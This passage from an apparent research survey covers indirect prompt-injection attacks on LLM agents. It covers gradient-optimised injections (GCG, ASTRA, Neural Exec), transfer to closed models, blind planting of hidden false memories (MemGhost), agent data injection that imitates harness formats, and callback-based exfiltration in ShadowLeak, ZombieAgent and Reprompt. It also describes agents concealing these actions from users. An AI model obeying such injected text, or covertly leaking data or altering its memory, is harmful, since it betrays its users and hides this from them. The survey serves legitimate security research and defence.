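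The grader limited TAP in the opposite way, by rating failed attacks as successful. It recognised every successful attack on Qwen3-4B, but only about half of the attacks it rated as successful had worked. TAP stops searching when a draft scores high enough, so some searches probably ended too early.

The average success rate of about 5% on GPT-5 doesn't show how the two versions of TAP differed. Universal TAP succeeded at least once on 30% of the pairs and single-task TAP on about 14%, so the universal wrappers worked on more pairs but less reliably on each. GPT-5 often asked for more details instead of acting, even when the injection included an instruction not to. These results aren't an upper limit on query attacks against such models. Nasr and colleagues' search, which had a larger query budget, broke most AgentDojo cases against an undefended GPT-5 Mini, though it counted a case as broken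 after a single success.

The evidence against gradients is also limited. Hofer and colleagues tested only one gradient method, and only on models with four billion parameters. They couldn't run TAP on one of these models, Gemma3-4B, for technical reasons, so the direct comparison comes from Qwen3-4B alone.

### Attacks that made better use of the weights

StruQ and SecAlign are defences that train a model to ignore instructions in text that special markers label as data. SecAlign's developers had reported that GCG almost never succeeded against it. Pandya and colleagues blamed GCG's weakness on its loss function and designed a different one for attacking both defences.

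The new attack, ASTRA, uses the model's attention. When a language model chooses its next token, components called attention heads each distribute a total weight of 1 over the earlier tokens. If all of that weight fell on the attacker's instruction, the model would in effect be reading nothing else, and would probably follow it. ASTRA therefore looks for tokens that minimise

$$L_{\text{att}} = \sum_{h} w_h (1 - a_h)$$

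where $a_h$ is the share of head $h$'s attention that falls on the attacker's instruction. The weight $w_h$ reflects how strongly the probability of the target output responds to small changes in that head's attention. The researchers computed these weights from gradients and set the lowest 75% to zero, since most heads made little difference. The search minimises the attention loss for 350 steps and then switches to ordinary GCG for 150.

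The next table gives success rates in per cent against SecAlign on 40 examples, first for GCG and then for ASTRA.

| Tokens the attacker may adjust | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 after the instruction | 12.5 → 20 | 32.5 → 75 |
| 5 before, 20 after | 32.5 → 57.5 | 57.5 → 77.5 |
| 10 before, 20 after | 35 → 60 | 60 → 80 |
| 15 before, 20 after | 45 → 72.5 | 70 → 82.5 |

ASTRA did better than GCG in every row with the same number of steps and candidates, although it took about twice as long. Both attacks had the weights, so the improvement came from using them differently. GCG also became far more effective with more tokens, so SecAlign's apparent immunity was partly due to the small token budget in the original tests. The extra tokens all went before the instruction, and Hofer and colleagues' results suggest that their position may have helped as much as their number.

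The StruQ results are harder to interpret. On Mistral, GCG broke 28 of 40 examples, and ASTRA then broke 10 of the remaining 12. On Llama, GCG broke 23 of 40, and ASTRA then broke 8 of the remaining 17. But ASTRA was a second attack on those examples, and another run of GCG from different starting tokens might also have broken some of them.

The task was also much easier than hijacking an agent. The model only had to begin its answer with one fixed word, and the attacker knew the entire input, which Pandya and colleagues say is often unrealistic. They left attacks that seek private data, where the attacker can't write the target output in advance, for later work. They cite *Imprompter* (2024) as using GCG to try to leak such data from a conversation's history.

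An attacker may not need access to the model's internals to break this kind of defence, since Nasr and colleagues' query search also defeated Meta SecAlign, a later defence in the same family. The tasks and models were different, so the two results don't show which kind of access is more efficient.

Weights can also help an attacker who doesn't know what the user will ask. In *Neural Exec*, Pasquini, Strohmeier and Troncoso (2024) used a GCG-style search to find wrappers that would make a model carry out any instruction placed inside them. For each training example, they recorded the model's answer to the attacker's instruction alone. They then put the wrapped instruction inside a larger prompt with a different task and searched for wrapper tokens that made the recorded answer more probable. They varied the tasks, surrounding text and instructions so that the wrapper couldn't depend on any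 one of them.

On 100 new combinations per model, the wrappers succeeded 91% of the time on average across four open-weight models, counting cases where the model also did the user's task. They were at least twice as effective as the best of 12 handwritten wrappers. The test used text tasks such as translation and summarising, and another language model judged success, so the 91% isn't comparable with success rates for agents that must make exact tool calls.

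Pasquini and colleagues also optimised their injections to reach the model intact. Many applications cut long documents into chunks and give the model only the chunks most relevant to the user's question. An injection fails if the software splits it or leaves out its chunk. The researchers therefore restricted the search to single-line wrappers and favoured those that least changed the apparent topic of the surrounding text. With chunks of 500 characters, a common default, about 80% of their injections reached the model whole. An attacker can measure whether injections reach the model using only the output of the software that ranks the chunks, so this step doesn't require the target's weights.

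### Estimating the loss of a closed model

The random version of GCG needs the loss but not the gradient, so it could run against a closed model if the attacker could work out the loss. Some interfaces return token probabilities. If the attacker can also supply the beginning of the model's reply, he can compute the loss one token at a time by entering the target output up to each token and checking the probability of the next. This is harder if the interface lists only the few most probable tokens, because the attacker then learns only that a missing target token is less probable than those listed. Pandya and colleagues name BEAST, GCQ and PAL as attacks that use target probabilities obtained indirectly from closed models.

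An attacker may also be able to estimate $L(x)$ through a fine-tuning service. A customer uploads example inputs and desired outputs, and the service adjusts a copy of the model to produce those outputs. It may also report the training loss, which measures how improbable the desired outputs were. The attacker can upload a draft injection as the input and his target as the desired output, then use the reported loss as his estimate. The estimate can be noisy because training changes the model and the service may average the loss over several examples. In *Fun-tuning*, Labunets and colleagues (2025) used this interface to study optimised injections against closed models.

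If no interface reports the probability of the target output, the attacker has to estimate it by submitting each draft many times and counting how often that output appears. This is impractical at the start of a search, when the target output hardly ever appears.

Price is an obstacle even when the loss is available. The GCG settings above require 256,000 evaluations, which are free on the attacker's own computer but would be expensive and easy to notice on a hosted service. Searches in which a language model writes the drafts need far fewer queries, and log-probabilities did not help Nasr and colleagues' version. An estimated loss is therefore most useful for searches that change one token at a time, and those need the most queries.

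### From one model to another

An attacker who can't get the loss of a closed model can run GCG on an open one and hope the resulting injection also works on the closed one. Hofer and colleagues tested this with injections they had developed on Qwen3-4B. They chose 20 task pairs where the injection had worked on that model at least once, then sent the same injections to seven other models.

| Target model | Single-task GCG | Universal GCG |
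|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7 | 22.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2 | below 2 |

Within the Qwen family, the attacks kept a good part of their effect even on a model almost sixty times larger. Universal injections kept about three quarters of their success rate on Qwen3-32B, while single-task injections kept two fifths, possibly because a wrapper that has to work for many tasks depends less on the quirks of one model. Some of the success may also come from the attacker's goal, which is written in plain words in the middle of every injection and might have worked without the optimised tokens.

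The attacks almost never transferred outside the family, even though Hofer and colleagues had selected pairs that favoured the attacker. Gemini 2.5 Flash was a partial exception. Differences in training and architecture probably matter more than the target's size, which can't be the main reason because the attacks still worked on the largest Qwen models.

These figures may underestimate what a determined attacker could achieve by optimising one injection against several open models at once. Hofer and colleagues note that this might improve transfer, but they did not test it. They also cite AutoInject (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to produce transferable suffixes and reports high success rates on several frontier models. GCG's failure to transfer from one small model therefore doesn't rule out transfer by other kinds of optimised text.

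Plain-language injections may transfer better than token noise, since models learn from similar human writing, while token noise exploits one model's parameters. *Neural Exec* offers some support. A wrapper that Pasquini and colleagues optimised for the OpenChat model from random tokens did worse than the best handwritten one on two of three other open models. When they started the search from a handwritten wrapper, the result was slightly less effective on OpenChat but clearly beat the handwritten ones on the other models. The researchers also wrote a new wrapper by hand, using features that recurred in the optimised ones. It worked on every model they tried and was about five times as successful against ChatGPT as earlier handwritten wrappers. An attacker with white-box access to open models can thus learn things that help against a closed one, even if the optimised text doesn't transfer.

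Attacks written in plain language often fail to transfer too. Dziemian and colleagues (2026) held a large public competition in attacking agents. Hofer and colleagues cite 95 attacks from it that succeeded against Qwen but failed against every closed model. People presumably wrote most of these in ordinary language. The number isn't a transfer rate, because it excludes attacks that did transfer.

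TAP's successful injections suggest why. Against Qwen3-4B, a general claim of authority and an order to drop the user's task often worked on the first attempt. GPT-5 mostly ignored such orders. The injections that worked on it presented the attacker's action as a normal part of the document, or as a step the agent had to complete before it could do the user's task. An attacker who practised only on Qwen3-4B would have had little reason to develop these subtler injections, because crude ones already worked. Practising on a model about as hard to fool as the target may therefore matter more than having the weights of an easier one.

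### Gradient attacks on live products

Transfer is much less of a problem when the product runs a model whose weights the attacker can download. In 2024, Pasquini and colleagues attacked HuggingChat, a public chat service that ran open-weight models and could search the web. They optimised a wrapper on Mixtral-8x7B, the service's default model, put a harmless instruction inside it, and hid the combined text on one author's personal web page. When they asked the service about that author, it retrieved the page and followed the instruction. The same text worked on the other chat models the service offered. They didn't need the service's exact prompt. However, this was a single demonstration, and they chose the question so that the service would retrieve the page.

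Fine-tuning an open model may not protect it from attacks optimised on the original. Pasquini and colleagues optimised a wrapper on Mistral-7B and tested it against five popular fine-tuned versions. Its success rate varied, but was higher than the best handwritten wrapper's on all five.

In *Rotten Apples*, a later paper, researchers at RSAC, the company behind the RSA security conference, attacked a model that Apple builds into its devices. They combined a Neural Exec wrapper with a method for getting past Apple's content filters, and succeeded on 76 of 100 test prompts. To their knowledge, users cannot read the model's weights. The attack is evidence that optimised text can work on a widely deployed closed model, but it doesn't show that gradients from an open model were enough, because the researchers don't explain how they computed the wrapper. RSAC reported the attack to Apple in October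 2025, and Apple released protections in March 2026.

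## Blind planting: one attempt with no view of the result

In the experiments described so far, the attacker could nearly always check whether an injection had worked on some model, and often on the target itself. Someone who emails an injection to a stranger usually can't check the target. Suppose the attacker from the mail example sends his best draft on Monday and has heard nothing by Friday. A spam filter may have caught the email, or the user may not have opened her assistant that week. The assistant may have read the email and ignored the instruction, or warned her about it. It may also have obeyed and done something he can't see, such as saving a false note in its memory. Each of these would call for a different next step, but he can't tell from the silence alone which is more likely.

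A blind attacker can send more emails, but he can't use the outcome of one to improve the next, even if he spreads them over weeks. The exception is when an injection makes the agent contact him, which is known as a callback.

### Practising on invented users

A blind attacker can still do his trial and error before delivery, by testing drafts on a shadow agent with invented users. Shi and colleagues give the objective for this kind of practice. With $N$ invented cases, each consisting of private data $p_i$ and a request $u_i$, a blind attacker looks for

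$$\hat{t} = \arg\max_{t \in T}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S\big(A'(p_i, u_i, t),\, p_i\big)$$

This is the earlier ideal objective, with the shadow agent $A'$ replacing the real agent $A$ and a success rate over invented cases replacing the average over real ones. Shi and colleagues write it equivalently as minimising the share of failures. Their attacker queries the real model, so their objective replaces only the cases.

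Each substitution introduces an error, because the shadow agent may differ from the real one and the invented cases from real ones. Write $\hat{D}$ for the invented cases, $D$ for the real ones, and $S_A$ for success against agent $A$. The gap between the success rate in practice and the real one then splits exactly into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat{D}}[S_{A'}] - \mathbb{E}_{D}[S_{A}] = \underbrace{\big(\mathbb{E}_{\hat{D}}[S_{A'}] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat{D}}[S_{A}]\big)}_{\text{wrong model}} + \underbrace{\big(\mathbb{E}_{\hat{D}}[S_{A}] - \mathbb{E}_{D}[S_{A}]\big)}_{\text{wrong tasks}}$$

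For example, an injection might work in 80% of practice runs, but on the real agent it might work in only 60% of the same invented cases and 45% of real ones. Practicing on the wrong model then accounts for 20 points of the gap and practicing on the wrong tasks for 15, but the blind attacker sees only the 80%. Because he only needs to know which draft is best, these errors do him little harm if they are about the same for every draft, but they hurt him if they change how the drafts rank.

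An injection may also fit the practice cases too closely, and Shi and colleagues' tests show how an attacker can limit this problem. For each scenario, they assembled 2,000 prompts, each with its own synthetic conversation, and divided them into training, validation and test sets. The search tried each draft on a random batch of 25 to 50 training prompts, which kept it from adapting to a few particular conversations. On a version of Gemini 2.0 without defences, at least one of three automated attacks in every scenario produced an injection that worked on over 70% of 500 test prompts.

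Those results provide little evidence about either error in the formula. The attacker had practised on the target model itself. Within a scenario, every prompt had the same system instructions and user request, and only the conversation and the private data changed. The tests also assumed that the agent always retrieved the planted content.

### Choosing an injection for an unknown model

An attacker who doesn't know the target's model can test his drafts on several shadow agents and weight the results by how likely he thinks each model is. The numbers here are purely illustrative. Suppose he believes the target runs model A with probability 0.5, B with probability 0.3 and C with probability 0.2. He has tuned one injection on A, and it succeeds on the three models 70%, 30% and 2% of the time. Its expected success rate is

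$$0.5 \times 0.70 + 0.3 \times 0.30 + 0.2 \times 0.02 = 0.444$$

He also has a second injection that does worse on A but varies less from model to model.

| Injection | Model A | Model B | Model C | Expected success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned on A | 70% | 30% | 2% | 44.4% |
| Steadier | 55% | 50% | 40% | 50.5% |

The steadier injection is the better choice. Its success rate is 15 points lower on A, which reduces the average by 7.5 points, but 20 points higher on B and 38 points higher on C, which together raise the average by 13.6. An injection that worked equally well on all three models would need a success rate of only 44.4% to match the one he tuned on A.

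The first injection would be the better choice if the attacker were more than about 64% confident that the target runs A, with the remaining probability still split three to two between B and C. If he could find out the model before sending anything, he would use the first injection against A and the second against B or C, and his expected success rate would rise to 58%.

Steadiness matters even more if he emails several people whose agents all run the same unknown model, such as ten employees of one company. If attempts on any given model succeed or fail independently, the chance of at least one success in ten is about 83% with the first injection and 99.8% with the second. Treating the first injection's ten attempts as independent chances of 44.4% would give 99.7%. That is far too high because all ten emails go to the same model, and if it is model C, which is resistant, they will probably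 all fail.

### One email to an agent with a memory

*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of blind planting. It covers personal agents that keep a long-term memory and can check a user's mail, either on request or on a schedule. The best known of the agents tested is OpenClaw, an open-source agent that stores its memory in text files. The paper's attack, MemGhost, sends one email meant to make the agent save a false fact or preference. The attack succeeds only if the agent saves the falsehood, doesn't reveal this in its visible reply, and behaves differently because of it in a later session.

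The attacker knows that an agent of this general kind will process the email, but not which model it uses, what is already in its memory, or what special rules the user has set. He also doesn't know what the user will ask, or whether the agent will read the email during a conversation (a foreground run) or a scheduled check (a background run), and he gets no feedback.

The preparation works as follows:

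1. The researchers build a shadow agent, a small program with a simulated set of memory files and an inbox. The shadow agent has to list its mail and open messages with tools, as a real agent would.
2. An attacker model writes an email designed to plant a given false memory, and the program puts it among harmless messages.
3. The shadow agent handles the inbox. The program records every change to its files and everything it would have shown the user.
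4. A judge model scores how well the agent adopted the false memory and how well its reply concealed this. The program combines the two scores into a reward.
5. The attacker model first learns from high-scoring emails that an earlier search found. It then practises by reinforcement learning while the program varies the shadow agent's model, system prompt, user request and type of run.

The shadow agent thus provides the feedback that the attacker can't get from the real target, and in more detail than most live products would give. After training, the attacker model writes one email for each new false memory without testing it on anything. Varying the shadow agent serves the same purpose as the steadier injection in the example, because it rewards emails that work under many conditions.

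Zhang and colleagues used 52 cases for training and tested the attack on 56 others. The table gives the percentage of test cases in which all three parts of the attack succeeded.

| Target agent and model | Background | Foreground |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | 87.5 | 75.0 |
| Claude Code SDK, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.4 | 48.2 |
| NanoClaw, GPT-5.4 | 80.4 | 78.6 |
| Hermes Agent, GPT-5.4 | 82.1 | 51.8 |

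Five handwritten attacks never succeeded against GPT-5.4 on OpenClaw or against Sonnet 4.6. The researchers also tuned each email separately on a shadow agent that ran GPT-5.4-mini, with the same scoring. On 20 of the test cases, these emails worked in 40% of background runs against GPT-5.4 and in none against Sonnet 4.6. Training on varied shadow agents may explain part of MemGhost's advantage, although MemGhost was also trained on many other cases before the test.

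The shadow agent closely imitated the layout of OpenClaw's workspace, including its memory and user-profile files and its scheduled mail checks. By default it ran GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller relative of the model in the main test. The 87.5% therefore applies to an attacker who has guessed most of the target's design correctly, which is realistic for popular open-source software.

The other targets are stronger evidence that the match doesn't have to be exact. Sonnet 4.6 comes from a different company than the shadow agent's default model, and the attack still worked in 40 of 56 background runs. However, the researchers built the Sonnet agent with Anthropic's software kit, so this result isn't from a finished Anthropic product. NanoClaw and Hermes have different harnesses from OpenClaw, and background success was only five to seven points lower on them. When the researchers replaced the memory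 files in OpenClaw and Hermes with a searchable database, background success was 85.7% on both.

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether scores on the shadow agent predicted success on real agents. Across emails from MemGhost and the other attacks, the correlation was 0.84. In about 93% of pairs with different scores, the higher-scoring email also had the higher average success rate. The shadow agent ran GPT-5.4 for this check, which made it more like one of the targets than the default training version was. Mixing attacks may also have raised the correlation, because it is easier to tell a trained attack from a crude handwritten one than to rank two good drafts.

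The wrong-tasks error shows most clearly in a test where the researchers added a sentence to the user's request, asking the agent to report what it had checked and done. On OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, foreground success fell from 75.0% to 1.8%, or one case in 56. The agent still saved the false memory in 67.9% of cases but nearly always revealed that something had happened. With Sonnet 4.6, success fell from 48.2% to 23.2%. An attacker who expected this request might have prepared for it, but a blind attacker could not learn that his email had reached a more careful user.

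Some models can also expose an attack in ways the attacker can't see. MiniMax-M2.5 saved the false memory in 98.2% of foreground runs, but the whole attack succeeded in only 21.4%. The model tended to show its working to the user, which revealed the attack.

The benchmark favours the attacker in two respects. The researchers began with 200 candidate cases and kept the 108 in which a false memory placed directly into OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 changed the agent's behaviour. This removed cases in which the last stage of the attack would have failed on the main target. They also started each test with the email already in the inbox, so the success rates don't account for the chance that a spam filter would block it. Because of sampling error with 56 cases, the 87.5% is consistent with a true rate from about 76% to 94%.

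### One attempt with the user's request in view

SAVOR, the method in *Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection*, also gets a single attempt at each test case and no feedback. A language model first reviews successful and failed attacks from training and writes general advice on what seemed to help or hurt for each kind of agent and attack goal. SAVOR tries alternative versions of the advice on a validation set, keeps the most successful and then freezes the collection. For each test case, it selects the relevant advice and writes one injection.

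The researchers tested it on Agent Security Bench (ASB), which simulates tool results, and on OpenClaw-IPI, their own benchmark, where the tools actually run. ASB had 200 test cases with attacker tools that were not in training, and OpenClaw-IPI had 60 with new attack goals. The next table gives percentage success rates, averaged over two defences that change the prompt.

| Benchmark | Target model | SAVOR | Best other attack | Lead (points) |
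|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASB | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.3 | 68.5 | 11.8 |
| ASB | Qwen3.5-Flash | 57.8 | 52.3 | 5.5 |
| ASB | GPT-5.4-mini | 56.5 | 53.3 | 3.2 |
| OpenClaw-IPI | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.5 | 75.0 | 7.5 |
| OpenClaw-IPI | Qwen3.5-Flash | 60.8 | 53.3 | 7.5 |
| OpenClaw-IPI | GPT-5.4-mini | 49.2 | 46.7 | 2.5 |

SAVOR came first in every setting, but each result is from a single run. The 2.5-point lead is a difference of three successes in 120 attempts, and the researchers advise treating the narrowest margins as ties. In four of the six settings, the runner-up was a general method for agent memory or self-improvement that they had adapted into an attack, so SAVOR's lead over attacks designed for injection was often larger.

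SAVOR cannot observe the outcome, but it has access to the user's request and the tool's description before it writes. It can therefore present the attacker's action as a natural step in fulfilling that request. MemGhost has to write its email without access to the request, so the two methods' success rates measure performance on different problems.

SAVOR's preparation was also far from blind. For ASB, it used records of 1,600 attacks on the defended agent. The paper calls this stage white-box because the attacker can read the agent's reasoning and actions, though not the model's weights. The attacker practised on the target agent and knew the real request, which removes most of both errors in the formula.

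This preparation helps to explain how SAVOR, with one attempt per test case, beat two rival methods in every setting. Those methods, one of which was IterInject, could query the target five times per case and revise their injections after each response, but they had no training runs. The result shows that extensive practice beforehand can help more than a few rounds of feedback at the end, though it doesn't show that feedback has little value.

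One experiment tested SAVOR when the attacker had prepared for the wrong defence. The researchers took advice learned under a defence that marks off untrusted text and used it against one that tells the model to ignore injected commands, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the target. On ASB, the attack succeeded 72.5% of the time, compared with 76.0% for advice learned under the right defence. On OpenClaw-IPI, it succeeded 68.3% of the time, compared with 83.3%. The paper reports that the transferred advice beat the best rival on both benchmarks, but its table shows a tie on OpenClaw-IPI. The 15-point drop on OpenClaw-IPI comes from only 60 cases, but it suggests that SAVOR would do worse if the attacker guessed the agent's defences wrong.

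### When the harness is predictable

An attacker who watches a target respond can learn how its harness arranges data. A blind attacker doesn't need to watch if the arrangement never changes and he can learn it beforehand. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that depend on this knowledge.

Most injections try to give the agent a new instruction. In agent data injection, the planted text instead imitates a fact that the agent normally gets from its own tools, such as who sent an email or which button is which on a web page. The agent carries on with the user's task, but with false information. This works because the harness puts trusted facts and a stranger's text into the same block of data, separated only by labels and punctuation. A language model infers what the punctuation probably means instead of applying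 strict rules as an ordinary program would, so it may accept an inexact imitation.

The attacker must know the target's data format, and some web agents make an important part of it easy to predict. The Hacker News, a security news site, reports that Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and Nanobrowser number the elements of a page in order. An attacker can therefore work out a button's number in advance, without seeing the victim's session, and use it in a product review on that page. The number will be wrong if the victim's page contains extra elements that shift the count. In the researchers' demonstration, an agent trying to open the rest of a review placed an order instead.

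OpenAI's Atlas browser gives each element a random identifier, and the attack failed against it. If the browser draws new identifiers for every session, practising with his own account won't help the attacker, because the victim's identifiers will be different. With a million possible values, a single blind guess would have a one-in-a-million chance of being right.

Adding a short random tag to the names of data fields was less effective, reducing attack success only from about 49% to 29%. This is probably because the browser's code must match an element's identifier exactly before it can click, whereas only the model interprets field names, and it may accept one without the right tag.

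Choi and colleagues tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The false data misled them in 31.3% to 43.3% of cases when it imitated a common structured format, and in 33.3% to 100% when it imitated web page data. Against defences built for agents, ordinary instruction injections succeeded at most 0.7% of the time, while agent data injection succeeded up to 50% of the time. An attacker who knew the format therefore had a good chance of success, even though he couldn't tell which attempts had worked. In the live products, a user could also stop the attack. Claude in Chrome asks the user to approve a click, although its prompt doesn't say which element the agent wants to click or why.

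How easily an attacker can learn the format depends on where the harness runs. They can read the code of an open-source agent and reverse-engineer one that runs on their own computer. A cloud service hides its format, but Woohyuk Choi told The Hacker News that the team had got GPT, Claude and Gemini models to reveal theirs through multi-turn jailbreaks. Choi said a company's larger and smaller models tend to share a format, so an attacker can extract it from the smaller one, which is easier to jailbreak.

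## How callbacks and visible side effects tell the attacker what happened

An attacker who emails an injection to a stranger stops being blind if the hijacked agent contacts him. Data theft almost always involves such contact, because stolen data is useless to the attacker until it reaches a place he can read. In the mail example, if the passport number arrives at the attacker's address, he knows that the assistant opened his email, followed the instruction and could send data out.

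### What a callback reveals

*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an injection produces such a callback and how often one arrives by accident. The researchers built an agent around a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, and had it summarise web pages. The harness automatically put each page's title, description and text into the model's context, which also held a secret. The researchers planted injections in the pages and logged every request to their own server. Requests arrived in 423 of 480 runs (88%), and in none of the 120 runs with harmless pages. In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's answer to the user looked harmless, so only the attacker learned what had happened.

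The 88% comes from an easy target, with one small model, a minimal system prompt and the secret in plain view. The absence of false alarms is more likely to hold for real products, because an agent has little reason to visit an address that appears only in the attacker's text. But many mail systems open the links in incoming messages to check for malware, so a bare request to the attacker's server may come from a scanner. A request that contains something from elsewhere in the user's mailbox is much stronger evidence that the agent sent it.

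Even without stolen data, the request gives the attacker a time, a source address and often a label for the software that sent it. The agent may add its model name, its tools or what the user asked for if the injection tells it to. These details help a blind attacker correct his guesses about the target's model and tasks.

Callbacks give the attacker a skewed picture of which models his targets run, however, because only agents that obeyed the injection send them. In the earlier example, the injection tuned on model A succeeded 70% of the time on A, 30% on B and 2% on C. Suppose the attacker sends it to many people, half of whose agents run A, 30% B and 20% C. About 79% of the callbacks will come from A and under 1% from C. If he mistook these for the models' actual shares, he would practise even more on A and neglect C, where his injection rarely works.

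### Out-of-band testing in ordinary web security

Security testers have long used callbacks to find flaws whose effects they can't see directly. In server-side request forgery, an attacker gets somebody else's server to make a request of his choosing, often without seeing the response. To look for this flaw, a tester puts a different address in each input she tries, all under a domain she controls, and watches the domain's logs. If a request for one of these addresses appears, she knows which input caused it, even if a program behind the website processed that input days later. Testers call the method out-of-band because the result comes back through a channel separate from the website. An attacker who puts a different address in each email can likewise tell which wording and recipient produced a callback.

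Lan and colleagues describe their attack as a form of server-side request forgery in which the model's reasoning comes between the attacker and the request. The attacker doesn't need to know the format of the request, because he can describe what he wants in ordinary language, but he is less certain of the result. A flawed program usually makes the request every time the same input reaches the flawed code. If a tester knows that her input got there and that the server can reach the internet, the lack of a callback is good evidence that the flaw is absent. An agent may obey an injection only once in fifty readings, so the lack of a callback after one reading is very weak evidence that the injection doesn't work.

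### What came back in three attacks on products

In *ShadowLeak*, the security company Radware describes an attack it demonstrated in 2025 on Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that can read the user's Gmail and takes five to 30 minutes to answer a question. While working on the user's request, the agent sent the researchers' server an employee's name and address from another email in the inbox. A real attacker would have had to wait for the user to make a suitable request, and would then have received the data within about half an hour. The user's employer could not have seen the data leave, because it was sent from OpenAI's servers rather than the user's device.

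When the researchers began developing the attack, the agent refused. Later versions of the attack sometimes produced a request that failed, and sometimes one that arrived without the personal data. An outside attacker who could see only his own server could have distinguished an empty request from a complete one, and so learned that the agent would contact his server but not yet send the data. The researchers could also tell a refusal from a request that failed on the way, which he could not, because they ran the agent and could read parts of its reasoning.

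Radware reports that the final email worked every time in repeated tests. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces the same wording but reports a 50% success rate in testing. Neither source gives the number of runs, and Radware had several versions of the email, so the two figures may come from different tests. At a 50% success rate, an attacker would receive no signal after half of the readings, even with a very good injection. Radware reported the problem in June 2025 and says OpenAI fixed it in early August, but does not explain what OpenAI changed.

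Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes attacks that worked under a later restriction, which let ChatGPT open web addresses exactly as it found them but not add data to them. The attack sent data one character per request, and the attacker identified each character by which of their addresses ChatGPT opened. Another version stored an instruction in ChatGPT's long-term memory, so that later messages from the user triggered further transmissions and the attacker kept receiving information. A third version sent email addresses from the inbox to the attacker's server, which automatically sent the same injection to each of them without anyone having to read the feedback first. Radware reported these attacks on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed them on 16 December. Radware published its findings in January, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*.

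Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes an attack that began when a user clicked a link that opened Microsoft Copilot Personal with a prompt already filled in, so the attacker didn't have to wait for an agent to find planted text. Copilot immediately contacted the attacker's server, which replied with the next instruction. In successive steps, Copilot sent the user's name, local time, location and a summary of the last conversation, and the server could base each new question on the previous answers. After the first callback, the attacker had something close to query access to the victim's session, and the exchange continued even if the user closed the chat. Microsoft had patched the flaw by the time Varonis described it. Varonis found that Copilot's protection against leaks had applied only to the first request, and advised vendors to keep such protections active across repeated actions.

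These demonstrations show how much a callback can contain, but not how often an outside attacker would receive one. The researchers arranged for the agent to read the injection, and none of the reports estimates how often somebody else's agent would read one sent by email or link.

### Signals that need no server

An attacker can also notice side effects of an agent's ordinary work. If an injection makes the agent reply to his email, the reply arrives in his inbox. A comment on a public page is visible to everyone, and a payment appears in the recipient's account. In Choi and colleagues' demonstration, false data in a product review led an agent to place an order, which a dishonest seller would have seen among his sales.

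Such signals usually contain less information than a request carrying stolen data. They are also more ambiguous, since a person rather than the agent may have written the reply or placed the order. But they are harder to block, because many users want an agent that sends mail and buys things. Other successful attacks produce no signal. An attacker who plants a false memory that changes the agent's advice a month later won't know it worked unless the advice leads to something he can see.

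### A search that gets one bit per attempt

Wang, Siu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentVigil*, built a search on a single bit of feedback per attempt. Their attacker can use the agent as an ordinary customer would and learns only whether the attempt worked, for example by checking whether the stolen information has arrived in the receiving inbox. The search works as follows:

1. The researchers collect injection templates from earlier work and public sources, with gaps for details such as the user's task and the attacker's goal.
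2. The program tries each template on many combinations of user task and attacker goal, and records success or failure.
3. It scores the template by the share of combinations in which it succeeded, with a bonus for any in which every earlier template had failed.
4. It picks a promising template, and a small language model shortens, expands or rephrases it, combines it with another, or writes a similar one.
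5. The program tests the new version as in step 2 and adds it to the collection.

One attempt gives only a yes or a no, but forty attempts on different tasks might give 13 successes, and the attacker can rank templates by their totals. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that success or failure alone is such a sparse signal that the search could become random, and Nasr and colleagues object to yes-or-no scores for the same reason. The starting templates reduce this problem because some of them already work, and the bonus rewards a template that solves a new case even if its overall success rate is low.

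The choice in step 4 has to balance templates that have done well against templates that the program has hardly explored. AgentVigil uses a standard rule called UCB1, which in general form gives template $i$ the priority

$$s_i + \kappa\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i}}$$

where $s_i$ is its score, $n_i$ is the number of times the search has visited it or its descendants, $N$ is the total number of visits and $\kappa$ sets the weight on exploration. Suppose $N$ is 50 and $\kappa$ is 0.2. A template with a score of 0.40 after 20 visits gets a priority of about 0.49, and one with a score of 0.30 after two visits gets 0.58. The program picks the second, because two visits are too few to rule out that its descendants will do better.

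Wang and colleagues tested the search on AgentDojo and on VWA-adv, a benchmark of attacks on agents that use websites. The program ran ten rounds on each, with three new templates per round on AgentDojo and ten on VWA-adv. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded on the cases used in the search.

| Benchmark and target model | Benchmark's own attacks | Starting templates | After the search |
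|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, o3-mini | 38 | 63 | 71 |
| VWA-adv, GPT-4o | 36 | 54 | 70 |

With the search, success rates were nearly double those of the benchmarks' own attacks, but more than half of each gain came from the starting templates. The search itself added 8 percentage points on AgentDojo and 16 on VWA-adv. The paper's tables list 60%, not 70%, for the five highest-scoring templates on VWA-adv. The AgentDojo rate counts a case as a success if any of five templates worked, so an attacker who could send only one would succeed less often.

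There is still good evidence that the single bits guided the search. When the researchers replaced the scoring and selection with random choice, progress on AgentDojo was markedly slower. On new cases against the same models, the best templates succeeded 65% of the time on AgentDojo and 59% on VWA-adv, compared with 34% and 44% for the benchmarks' own attacks. They transferred less well to some other models. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, they succeeded on 4% of new AgentDojo cases, compared with 8% for the benchmark's own attacks.

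These rates are for older models. The software developer Simon Willison quotes an evaluation in which none of 720 attack attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in Claude Code's auto mode, though he wants more independent confirmation. A search guided only by successes would have had nothing to guide it in that evaluation.

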